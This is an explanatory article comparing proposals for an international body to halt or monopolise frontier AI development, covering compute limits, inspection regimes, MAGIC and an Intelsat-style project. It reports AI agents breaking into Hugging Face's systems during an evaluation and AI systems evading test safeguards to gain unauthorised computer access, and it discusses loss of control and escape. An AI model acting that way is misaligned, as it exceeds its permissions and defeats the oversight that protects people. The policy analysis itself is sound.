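# An international institution as the actor that secures the exit from AI risk

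## What it would mean for an international body to secure the exit

Some plans for surviving the arrival of very advanced artificial intelligence (AI) give the decisive job to an international body. In some of these plans, the body enforces a worldwide limit on how capable AI systems may become. In others, only that body may build the most advanced systems, and it does so on behalf of many states. Governments have not yet created such a body, but they can cite older institutions as precedents, chiefly the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, and CERN, the physics laboratory that a group of mostly European states runs jointly. Since 2025, the United Nations has also had two small AI bodies.

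The plans address a global catastrophe that could result from someone using AI as a weapon or from people losing control of it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, one of the two UN bodies, uses "loss of control" in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) for cases where an AI system acts on its own and people cannot reliably steer, limit or shut it down. The Panel was writing about an incident that summer in which AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while the developer OpenAI was evaluating the agents. Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, said the case combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty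 as reassuring either. Most of the plans concern a later stage, superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks.

### The exit and existential security

"The exit" means a lasting end to the period in which advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. Most of the difficulty is in making it last. *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, an essay by the research group Convergence Analysis, calls the lasting condition existential security, a state in which the existential risk from AI is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future with care. The essay proposes that the "expected time to failure" should be several hundreds or thousands of years.

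That is a strict requirement. If the chance of catastrophe is the same every year, *p*, then the expected wait for a catastrophe is 1/*p* years and the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An expected wait of a thousand years means a risk of 0.1% a year, which gives humanity about a 90% chance of getting through a century. At 1% a year, that chance drops to 37%.

Convergence Analysis argues against people who see risk management as a task without end, in which the risk never becomes negligible. It says any non-negligible risk makes catastrophe all but certain given enough time. This is true if the risk stays constant, but not if it falls fast enough. A risk that starts at 1% a year and halves every decade adds up to less than 20% over all future time. So an international body would have to keep reducing the risk for decades, through changes of government and technology, which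 may not be easier than delivering near-perfect safety from the day it opened.

Convergence Analysis does not count the nuclear world as existentially secure, even though there has been no nuclear war since 1945, because mutual deterrence works only to the extent that the nuclear powers behave like rational agents. A pause in AI development that held only while people were frightened would not count as secure either. Apart from the odds of survival, the essay also requires the end state to keep humanity's options open, so a regime that removed the danger by making a tyranny permanent would not qualify.

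### Why a plan has to name an actor

Convergence Analysis calls the desired end state an endgame, and it calls an endgame together with a strategy for reaching it a theory of victory. The strategy has to be plausible, which rules out persuading every major AI company to stop voluntarily at the same time. It also has to "prescribe action". An unforeseen technical barrier that halted AI development forever would be a good endgame, but nobody can act on the hope of one. Someone has to carry out the prescribed action, and whoever a plan relies on to bring about the exit is its securing actor.

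If a plan doesn't name who will carry it out, readers can't see most of what it requires. Shortly after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed an international authority with "the sole power to make the new bombs", control of all uranium, and armed forces to guard it. Any internationalist of the day could have proposed the same goal, and some, such as Albert Einstein, wanted a full world government. Russell's plan was for the United States to bring this about by using its temporary superiority to insist on disarmament, fighting one or two short wars if necessary. The physicist Niels Bohr tried instead to bring Washington and Moscow to an understanding before an arms race began. Russell's plan required an American president willing to go to war, while Bohr's required Stalin's agreement. Bohr's effort failed before that stage, after a bad meeting with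 Churchill.

The same gap exists with AI. Convergence Analysis discusses three theories of victory without choosing between them. An indefinite moratorium on development beyond some threshold would take unprecedented global coordination and tight control over computing power, and an international body is the obvious candidate to run it. An "AI Leviathan" is a single well-controlled AI system or AI-enhanced agency with the power to enforce existential security. States could create one together, or one actor could create it before anyone else does. Under "defensive acceleration", developers advance defensive uses of AI ahead of offensive ones, and no single actor secures the exit.

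### Advising, supervising and securing

International bodies have very different degrees of responsibility in such plans. An adviser gathers evidence and leaves every decision to governments. A supervisor checks how states and companies run their own AI programmes against standards they have accepted. Its reports may help or embarrass them, but whether the world escapes the danger still depends on the states and companies. A securing actor is itself responsible for ending the danger. A body has this role if the plan would have no other way to end the danger without it, and is advising or supervising if another way would remain, however clumsy.

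A body that secures the exit must meet a stricter standard than one that only advises. An adviser does well if it is right most of the time, but a securing actor that finds nine secret programmes out of ten has failed if the tenth produces an uncontrollable superintelligence.

A body with that job would need authority, technical capacity, a decision procedure and enforcement. Each comes down to a fairly concrete question:

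- Authority: may its inspectors enter a data centre when the owner and the host government both want them out?
- Technical capacity: once inside, can they tell forbidden work from permitted work on the same machines?
- Decision procedure: can its members rule that a powerful state has broken the rules before that state finishes what it started?
- Enforcement: if the state carries on regardless, who stops it?

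Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. For example, excellent inspectors are of little use if the board cannot agree on what they found.

The plans give the body one of two mandates. A verifier checks that states and firms keep agreed limits and builds no advanced AI itself. A sole developer is the only body allowed to build the most advanced AI. It also needs most of the verifier's powers, because its monopoly lasts only while someone makes sure that nobody else is building such systems, and it must make its own systems safe. In return, it offers a way to get the benefits of advanced AI, while a verifier can only keep the limits in place until the danger passes or someone finds a safe way to go beyond them.

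### Compute, and why control is thinkable at all

Both mandates depend on being able to see and limit compute, the chips and processing power that developers use to train and run AI. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. In a training run, chips pass data through the model, measure how far its output is from the target and adjust the numbers slightly to shrink the error, again and again for weeks or months. All of this is arithmetic. One arithmetic operation by a chip is a FLOP (short for floating-point operation), and the total number of FLOP gives the size of the run:

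total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds

If 20,000 chips can each do 10^15 operations a second and achieve 40% of that for 100 days, they perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in total. One such chip would need nearly 5,500 years to do the same work. A developer therefore needs thousands of chips working together, as well as buildings, a great deal of electricity and a supplier. Inspectors can look for all of those, but they have little hope of tracking ideas or software.

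Very few companies supply the hardware for advanced AI. In its first report, of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists steps in the supply chain where a single firm holds 80% or more of the world market. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the leading-edge chips, and NVIDIA, in the United States, designs the ones for AI. Computing power is also concentrated. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. A rule that bound a handful of companies and governments would therefore reach most of the hardware that matters, which would not be true of a similar rule for laptops, for example.

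These figures cover only known clusters, and a state that meant to cheat would try to keep its clusters off the list. By these figures, two countries hold nine-tenths of what an international body would have to control, so the body would depend on the states it was supposed to bind. Controlling chips also does more to control how a model is made than what happens to it afterwards. As Convergence Analysis points out, people can copy, distribute or steal a trained model in a way that has no nuclear equivalent. The Panel similarly notes that developers who publish their models for anyone to download cannot take them back.

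Training methods also improve, getting the same capability from fewer FLOP, so a fixed FLOP limit allows more capable models every year unless the body keeps lowering it. Nobody knows how far this can go. If a dangerous model could one day be trained or run on a home computer, controlling data centres would delay the danger, possibly for a long time, but would not by itself secure the exit.

### What exists at the end of 2026

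On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up the UN's two AI bodies, the Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Neither body may inspect a data centre, forbid a training run or build a frontier system, meaning one of the most capable AI systems at a given time. The American and British AI institutes also lack these powers, and test models by agreement with the developers. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, which probably reflects how little it required of anyone.

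The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country or institution. Its task is to assess existing research and produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, along with shorter thematic briefs when it chooses. The resolution confines it to the non-military domain and gives it no right to demand data from a company or a state. It has published the July report, a September brief on the Hugging Face incident and a November brief on how countries can build up their own AI capacity. When the co-chairs presented the July report, they deliberately declined to recommend policies, which is reasonable for an adviser. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

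The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments and others discuss cooperation. Two co-chairs then write a summary. The first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The summary focuses on gaps in infrastructure and skills, human rights and the protection of children. Tanner and colleagues note that in the written consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. So the states that would have to found a securing body mostly came to Geneva wanting to build up their AI capacity.

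National institutes have more direct access to the technology. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, and older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute also tests models by arrangement with their developers. These institutes have some of the technical capacity that a securing actor would need, but they lack the authority. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 sets up a voluntary framework in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and it expressly states that it creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance. Some jurisdictions require disclosures, but the Panel finds that government experts still receive mainly the test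 data that developers choose to share. Developers also decide how much risk would lead them to hold a model back, and nobody outside verifies these thresholds.

At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with "independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Even if states adopted everything he asked for, the result would be supervision. Guterres wants compatible national approaches, independent tests of advanced models and cross-border reports of serious incidents, according to the Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. The newspaper describes the summit's closing declaration as a political appeal and found no evidence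 of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

The scheduled opportunity to change the mandates is a review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement among UN members to cooperate more closely on digital technology. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create both bodies, said the review, in 2027 or 2028, could give them "more teeth" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). He meant work on norms and principles. States can also propose a new General Assembly resolution at any time, but none has yet proposed one that would create an inspectorate.

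## Plans for an agency that inspects and enforces a halt

No state has proposed an AI inspectorate at the UN, but researchers have drafted treaties for one. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. They think this could take decades.

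The halt has to be worldwide because the leading countries are not far ahead of the rest. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let everyone else carry on, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### Limits on training

The central rule is a ban on any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers could train any model below 10^22 FLOP without permission. Runs between the two limits would need permission, and inspectors would monitor them.

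Leading developers long ago exceeded the proposed ban's training limit of about 10^24 FLOP. A run on 20,000 chips for 100 days would use about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 70 times the limit. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model known for its low cost, exceeded the limit, using about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

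People could keep using the models they already have. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 FLOP threshold, and the developers of many had published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so nobody could take them back. The coalition could still prevent large changes to these models, so the agreement bans training them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

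A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would first submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only training methods on an approved list. During the run, the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff, could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it found worrying abilities. It could also authorise exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

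Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation went into it. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use FLOP as a proxy. Their draft also presumes that any unauthorised run over the limits aims at superintelligence, so inspectors do not have to prove what the developer intended.

### Chips outside monitored sites

A FLOP limit does little if inspectors cannot find the chips, so outside monitored sites the agreement allows no more than 16 "H100-equivalents" in one place or network. The H100 is an NVIDIA chip for AI work, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Very few individuals own that many, though a well-funded university lab might. Companies could keep larger clusters and run existing models on them, but only in declared facilities under inspection.

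The number 16 follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume a number format that doubles the H100's usual speed, and that developers achieve half of this in practice, which comes to about 10^15 useful operations a second. The time a run takes is then:

seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 10^15)

A small lab with sixteen chips could pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP undetected in about a week, but it would have to run them at full capacity for two years to reach the ban at 10^24. The owner of 100,000 chips would reach it in under three hours. Occasional visits could not prevent that, and the agreement requires continuous on-site monitoring, for example by inspectors, cameras and power measurements. If inspectors cannot verify what a set of chips is doing, the operator has to switch it off.

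Each state would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, move it to a declared site and register it. An appendix to the same paper gives a slower schedule, in which authorities register clusters of 1,000 chips by day 10, clusters of 100 by day 100 and clusters of 16 only in the second year. That would miss the treaty's deadline but might be good enough, since 100 chips would need 117 days to reach the ban's threshold and 16 would need two years. It would not be enough if several owners found a way to train one model across their hidden clusters.

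The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards. Its members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to states outside it, which would give states that wanted chips a reason to join. To leave, a member would have to give a year's notice and then hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

The main weakness here is breakout time, the time a violator needs to go from openly breaking the rules to having the forbidden capability. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take. If it took 10^27 FLOP, a government that threw the inspectors out of a site with 100,000 chips could reach that total in less than four months. Scher and colleagues concede that a violator might need a decade or more if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them. They chose to keep the chips to preserve the safe uses of AI,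 and they rely on strong verification and the will to enforce the rules to make up for the shorter warning.

### Limits on research

Better training methods would weaken these limits. According to Scher and colleagues, the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no permission, would match a run of 10^24 FLOP today in a little over four years. The coalition would have to keep lowering the chip limit too, until it covered home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

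The agreement therefore restricts research as well as hardware. The restrictions cover research on better ways of training general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered small clusters, and faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body would classify each activity as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring, while states would have to stop prohibited work and could not fund, publish or teach it. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and say they are not excited about it, but they don't think a halt can last without it.

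The limits on AI research are the hardest part of the agreement to verify. The top AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred may be critical. American and Chinese officials could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. That might well work for known experts in today's methods, but Scher and colleagues admit that a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Neither chip counts nor interviews with known experts would be likely to reveal such a project. The agreement offers whistleblowers protection and asylum, but this helps only if someone inside the project is willing to report it.

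### What would end the halt

The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once several conditions hold:

- researchers in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have solved the field's problems successfully for years
- there is an established consensus that their methods work for superintelligence
- there are strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI
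- a globally monitored project exists to develop AI with due caution

Governments could add conditions of their own, such as a solution to mass unemployment or to the concentration of power.

These conditions appear in the paper's discussion but not in the fifteen articles of its draft treaty. The articles provide for a review conference every three years and let the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, change the agreement by consensus. The two governments could therefore end the halt whenever both wanted to, whatever alignment researchers thought, and the halt would remain in force for as long as either one objected to ending it and stayed in the treaty. Writing the conditions into the treaty would fix this only if someone independent of both governments judged whether the world had met them.

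The halt also has to last until researchers find a safe way to go beyond it. A halt with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has about a 55% chance of lasting thirty years. Scher and colleagues admit that it may be impractical to maintain the agreement for as long as necessary. They expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

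### The authors' verdict and the costs they concede

Scher and colleagues believe their proposal would be "technically sufficient to forestall the development of ASI [artificial superintelligence] if implemented today", but they say the political will to adopt it does not exist. The conference version (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, July 2026) repeats both judgments word for word.

The first judgment depends heavily on the word "today". The agreement mainly controls how developers train models and does much less to control how people use existing ones. This is enough only while no existing model could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of designing its successors. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models could not obviously do that design work. Once a model could, inspectors would have to check what it was working on, which is far more invasive than checking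 whether a training run is under way. They say this verification could become very expensive or even impossible. Their 2025 judgment therefore needs rechecking each year against that year's models.

They acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections could also leak commercial or military secrets. A system that tracks chips and researchers could serve an authoritarian government, but they think the present race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

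Whether a long halt is worth these drawbacks depends largely on how hard alignment is. Some researchers hope for a much shorter pause, in which AI systems themselves do most of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that systems strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. If there is a range in between, where AI is useful for this work and still controllable, a halt of decades is a precaution with very large drawbacks. Otherwise, a pause of five years may only delay the catastrophe. Nobody has shown whether such a range exists. Scher and colleagues argue that governments should prepare for a long halt because they can always end it early.

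MIRI answers doubts about political will by saying that, for many policies, adoption looks impossible "right up until it suddenly isn't", for instance after a crisis or a near miss. It suggests that the United States and China proceed gradually. They would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and start to track their own chips. They would then notify each other of major training runs, and only after that negotiate limits and test inspection methods together. The early steps would be useful on their own, but they would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

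### The book's International Superintelligence Agency

An earlier treaty draft differs from the later agreement mainly in giving an international agency much more to do. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published in September 2025. The draft states that its writers are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law. It sets the same training limits as the later agreement and the same limit of 16 chips, which is twice the number the book had called clearly safe. Much of the wording is also identical.

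The book's draft sets up an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all member states, a 15-seat council that decides mostly by majority vote, and a permanent staff. The agency approves training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and a developer may go ahead if the agency does not answer within 30 days. It monitors data centres and chip factories, interviews researchers and sends its own officials to inspect suspected sites. In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, states do most of this work and a technical body coordinates them. American and Chinese inspectors approve the training runs, and the two governments interview the researchers and run their own verification programmes.

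The two drafts also differ in how they handle information and who funds the work. The International Superintelligence Agency would keep what it learned about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation, in which case it would inform all members. The Coalition Technical Body would have to give everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. This difference would matter a great deal to a smaller country that hosted valuable data centres, or to a company worried about espionage. All members would pay for the agency, while only the members of the Executive Council would pay for the technical body.

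The later agreement goes further in one respect, because it mentions on-chip devices that would let the Executive Council remotely disable chips whose use nobody could verify. These devices would give the council a direct means of enforcement, but the two governments on the council would control them, not the technical body.

Both drafts leave the rest to states, and neither gives its body spies or forces of its own. States pass the laws, punish researchers who break them and gather most of the intelligence. If a violator carries on, states impose sanctions or, as a last resort, attack its data centres.

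On paper, the International Superintelligence Agency has the authority, technical staff and decision procedure that a securing actor needs, and relies on its members for enforcement. The Coalition Technical Body is closer to a secretariat. If it disappeared, the United States and China could keep most of the halt going through their own inspectors and intelligence services, so those two governments are the securing actor in that plan. Scher and colleagues designed it this way because they think decision-making power should reflect the existing balance of power. Their plan may be easier for Washington and Beijing to accept than the book's agency, but it gives other states very little protection if the two decide to relax the limits together.

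### Narrower proposals

Other proposals would give an international body a smaller role, and none of them would halt frontier development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) combines four institutions. Under the first, national regulation, governments would require risk assessments and prior approval for the largest training runs, along with reports on how data centres use their chips. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national regimes. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would bar a state from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified its regulation. Finally, the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs in a joint public-private project.

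Belfield's plan uses access to chips for enforcement. This is a strong incentive for any country that has to import them, but it would not work on the United States, which designs most of them, and it would work less well on China as Chinese companies learned to make their own. These two countries have nine-tenths of the known computing power. The agency would also act as a supervisor, judging whether each country regulates AI properly, but it would not be responsible for ending the danger, and frontier systems would continue to advance in the American-led project.

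Unlike the treaty drafts, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the office of the Finnish president on 21 September 2026, had governments behind it. It responds to recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real computers. It calls on companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also says UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

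The page listed 22 signatories that day: leaders or foreign ministers from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland (both president and prime minister), Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and the president of the European Commission. Neither the United States nor China was among them. ASML is based in the Netherlands, so the group includes one of the governments that could restrict the supply of chipmaking machines, but the main chip designers and manufacturers are outside the countries listed.

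The wording commits the signatories to very little. An institution that can "enable verification" might send inspectors into data centres, or it might only publish guidance for national inspectors. The Call does not define the capability thresholds. When a model crosses one, the institution would convene states, whereas under the MIRI agreement the technical body could order the developer to pause. The Call therefore leaves the institution's authority and technical capacity to later negotiations, and it has no procedure for making or enforcing binding decisions.

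Three weeks later, on 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter on AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, they want an international body to set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry of significant security incidents, with the registry eventually made public. They also want developers to keep frontier models at first on computers with no connection to outside networks, under independent oversight. They consider voluntary commitments by companies inadequate.

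*Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, an article on the technology site Lowyat.NET, quotes the letter as blaming some recent incidents on "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and he has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than an existential risk. Better containment would be a sensible response to either problem, so the two sides are closer on this point than they appear.

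But containment standards only limit where a model can run. A developer could follow them perfectly and still train a superintelligence, which might then escape. The letter asks organisations to adopt the standards immediately while governments work towards a formal oversight regime. Until governments agree on that regime, the body has no authority to stop a training run and no way to force a developer or a state to comply.

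The table sets out the five proposals. The trigger is the event or activity that would make the body, or the states behind it, act.

| Plan | Mandate | Trigger | Enforcer | End condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement, by Scher and colleagues | Verifier, with states doing most of the checking | Training above 10^24 FLOP, more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, or prohibited research | Member states, chiefly the United States and China | Suggested: proven alignment methods and controls on misuse. The United States and China decide |
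| Treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It | Verifier, with an agency that approves, monitors and inspects | The same training and chip limits, and broader research limits | Member states, sometimes on the agency's recommendation | None in the text. The council can change the limits, but amending the treaty needs every member's acceptance |
| Four institutions, by Belfield | Supervisor of national regulation | A state without certified regulation seeks advanced chips | States that control chip exports | No halt to end |
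| Call for Control | Standards, help with verification, and meetings of states | AI crosses capability thresholds, still undefined | None named | None named |
| Scientists' letter, as reported by CNA | Containment standards and an incident registry | Development or testing of cyber-capable AI | Left to a future oversight regime | No halt to end |

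## Plans for a single international developer

One condition MIRI's researchers suggest for ending their proposed halt is a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. Other plans start with such a project and make it the only developer.

### MAGIC

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a treaty body that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that can do most of what people can do.

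The monopoly would depend on a moratorium. Member states would forbid anyone outside MAGIC to carry out a training run above a set size. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10^24 FLOP, the figure MIRI later chose for its ban. Members would order cloud-computing companies to block larger runs and would check each other's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues say this needs no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of training runs. That looks optimistic, since some of the largest developers train on their own machines and a government that meant to cheat probably wouldn't rent chips. The plan also includes hardware controls, such as a directory of chips and a ban on exporting chips or chipmaking equipment to states that stay out or break the rules.

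MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and look for designs that people can understand and whose abilities have known bounds. It would make these models more capable only slowly, and only after proving the designs safe. If it couldn't prove them safe, it would stop and wait. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence for such designs so far. They also warn that if a technique for getting the same ability out of a smaller model leaked, it could make the largest models much more powerful. MAGIC would therefore vet its findings before sharing them, even with scientists from member states.

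MAGIC's staff would work at one of the most secure facilities on Earth, cut off from the internet. They would undergo background checks, and anyone who gave away secrets would face prison. The proposal suggests Singapore as an example of a suitable neutral location. It cites the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large secrets can be kept. The project is a poor example because, although it kept its secret from the American public, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence in 1945. MAGIC would have to prevent such leaks with a staff drawn from rival states.

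Members would give up their own programmes in return for a share of the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to come from narrow systems for science and medicine, whose results MAGIC could pass to every member at almost no cost. If general-purpose systems later proved safe, members would share the profits from those too. But wide membership conflicts with secrecy, so they suggest that many states join the moratorium and only a few take part in the most advanced research, which would leave most members dependent on a laboratory whose work they could not see.

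Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address political feasibility or the rules needed to enforce the ban. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national moratoria and turn these into a treaty. Their paper therefore describes what the laboratory would do in much more detail than how the world would come to accept it.

### A Narrow Path

Andrea Miotti, one of the three, leads the campaign group ControlAI, whose plan *A Narrow Path* appeared in 2024. In Phase 0, governments would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, they would create international institutions to keep that ban stable, including an International AI Safety Commission to oversee the limits and a joint laboratory called GUARD. Competitors to GUARD would remain banned. In Phase 2, according to *A Narrow Path*, researchers would develop ways to measure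 intelligence and to engineer AI that is safe by design, as foundations for "transformative AI under human control".

Separating the commission from the laboratory is useful because a laboratory that judges its own safety has a reason to be lenient. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, would similarly separate an international joint laboratory from the agency that sets standards and monitors compliance. Low-risk AI would need no international regulation, and developers of higher-risk AI would need licences. Only the joint laboratory could develop very high-risk AI, and nobody, including the laboratory, could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until there were sufficient safety measures.

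Readers on the forum LessWrong found gaps in *A Narrow Path*'s ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems. The plan's authors told one critic that the ban covers only systems "found" through mathematical optimisation, which would leave ordinary software alone. The critic replied that this still includes nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. Another reader thought the main weakness was that better algorithms are hard to stop by monitoring large data centres.

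### A project modelled on Intelsat

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a project led by the United States instead of seeking worldwide control. He models it on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. He calls the plan tentative, and the research group Forethought published it as work in progress that it doesn't currently plan to continue.

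Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains the attraction of such a plan. The United States could have built Intelsat's satellite network alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and a system that reached developing countries. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European states, Canada, Japan and Australia. It started with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules kept its share above half. Important decisions needed another 12.5% on top of the American share, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969. The interim agreements made this speed possible but committed the members to renegotiate, and the definitive agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40%.

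MacAskill's version would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are there because the chip industry depends on them. Votes would follow ownership, which the plan divides as follows:

- 52% for the United States
- 15% for the other eight founders together
- 10% for all countries in good standing, meaning those that have agreed to stop training frontier models
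- 23% for sale in stages to other states, companies and individuals, although only states could vote

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or how to limit its goals, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight founders.

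The draft treaty in the appendix omits the founders' condition, so the United States could in some cases take major decisions alone. If companies had bought the whole 23%, or nobody had bought any of it yet, and only shares that carry votes count, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%.

The plan also gives the allies some physical control. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt its models and split them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree to unlock them. These measures guard against the United States seizing the project after it builds AGI.

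This monopoly is much narrower than MAGIC's. Members could train models of up to 10^27 FLOP on their own, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. They could train larger ones with the project's approval, provided that monitors checked they were not giving the model the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. A companion note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that a joint project should restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, especially automating AI research, and should encourage useful ones such as forecasting. The note expresses uncertainty about whether this is technically feasible. If it isn't, a limit of 10^27 FLOP leaves rivals a lot of room to compete with the project.

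China could join but would not be a founder, and the plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Countries that stopped frontier training would receive cheap access to the project's models, part of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would cut off AI-related trade with countries that did not stop. These terms are a fairly weak offer to China, which would have to give up its own frontier work for a minority stake in a project that the US mostly ran. Forethought accepts that China is less likely to join this project than one led by the UN, and that this could lead to racing or conflict. Until China joined or stopped frontier training, the project would have a monopoly only among allies and could not secure the exit from AI risk.

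Intelsat's monopoly did not last. According to Forethought, it had nearly all of the international market for over a decade, but armed forces had their own satellites throughout and the Soviet Union launched a small rival network in 1971. Domestic systems, regional systems and fibre-optic cables followed, and member states privatised Intelsat in 2001. This competition did no harm, because a second satellite network endangers nobody. Intelsat is good evidence that allies can set up a joint project quickly and accept unequal votes, but poor evidence that they could keep everyone else, let alone each other's armed forces, out of a technology.

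### The Atomic Development Authority

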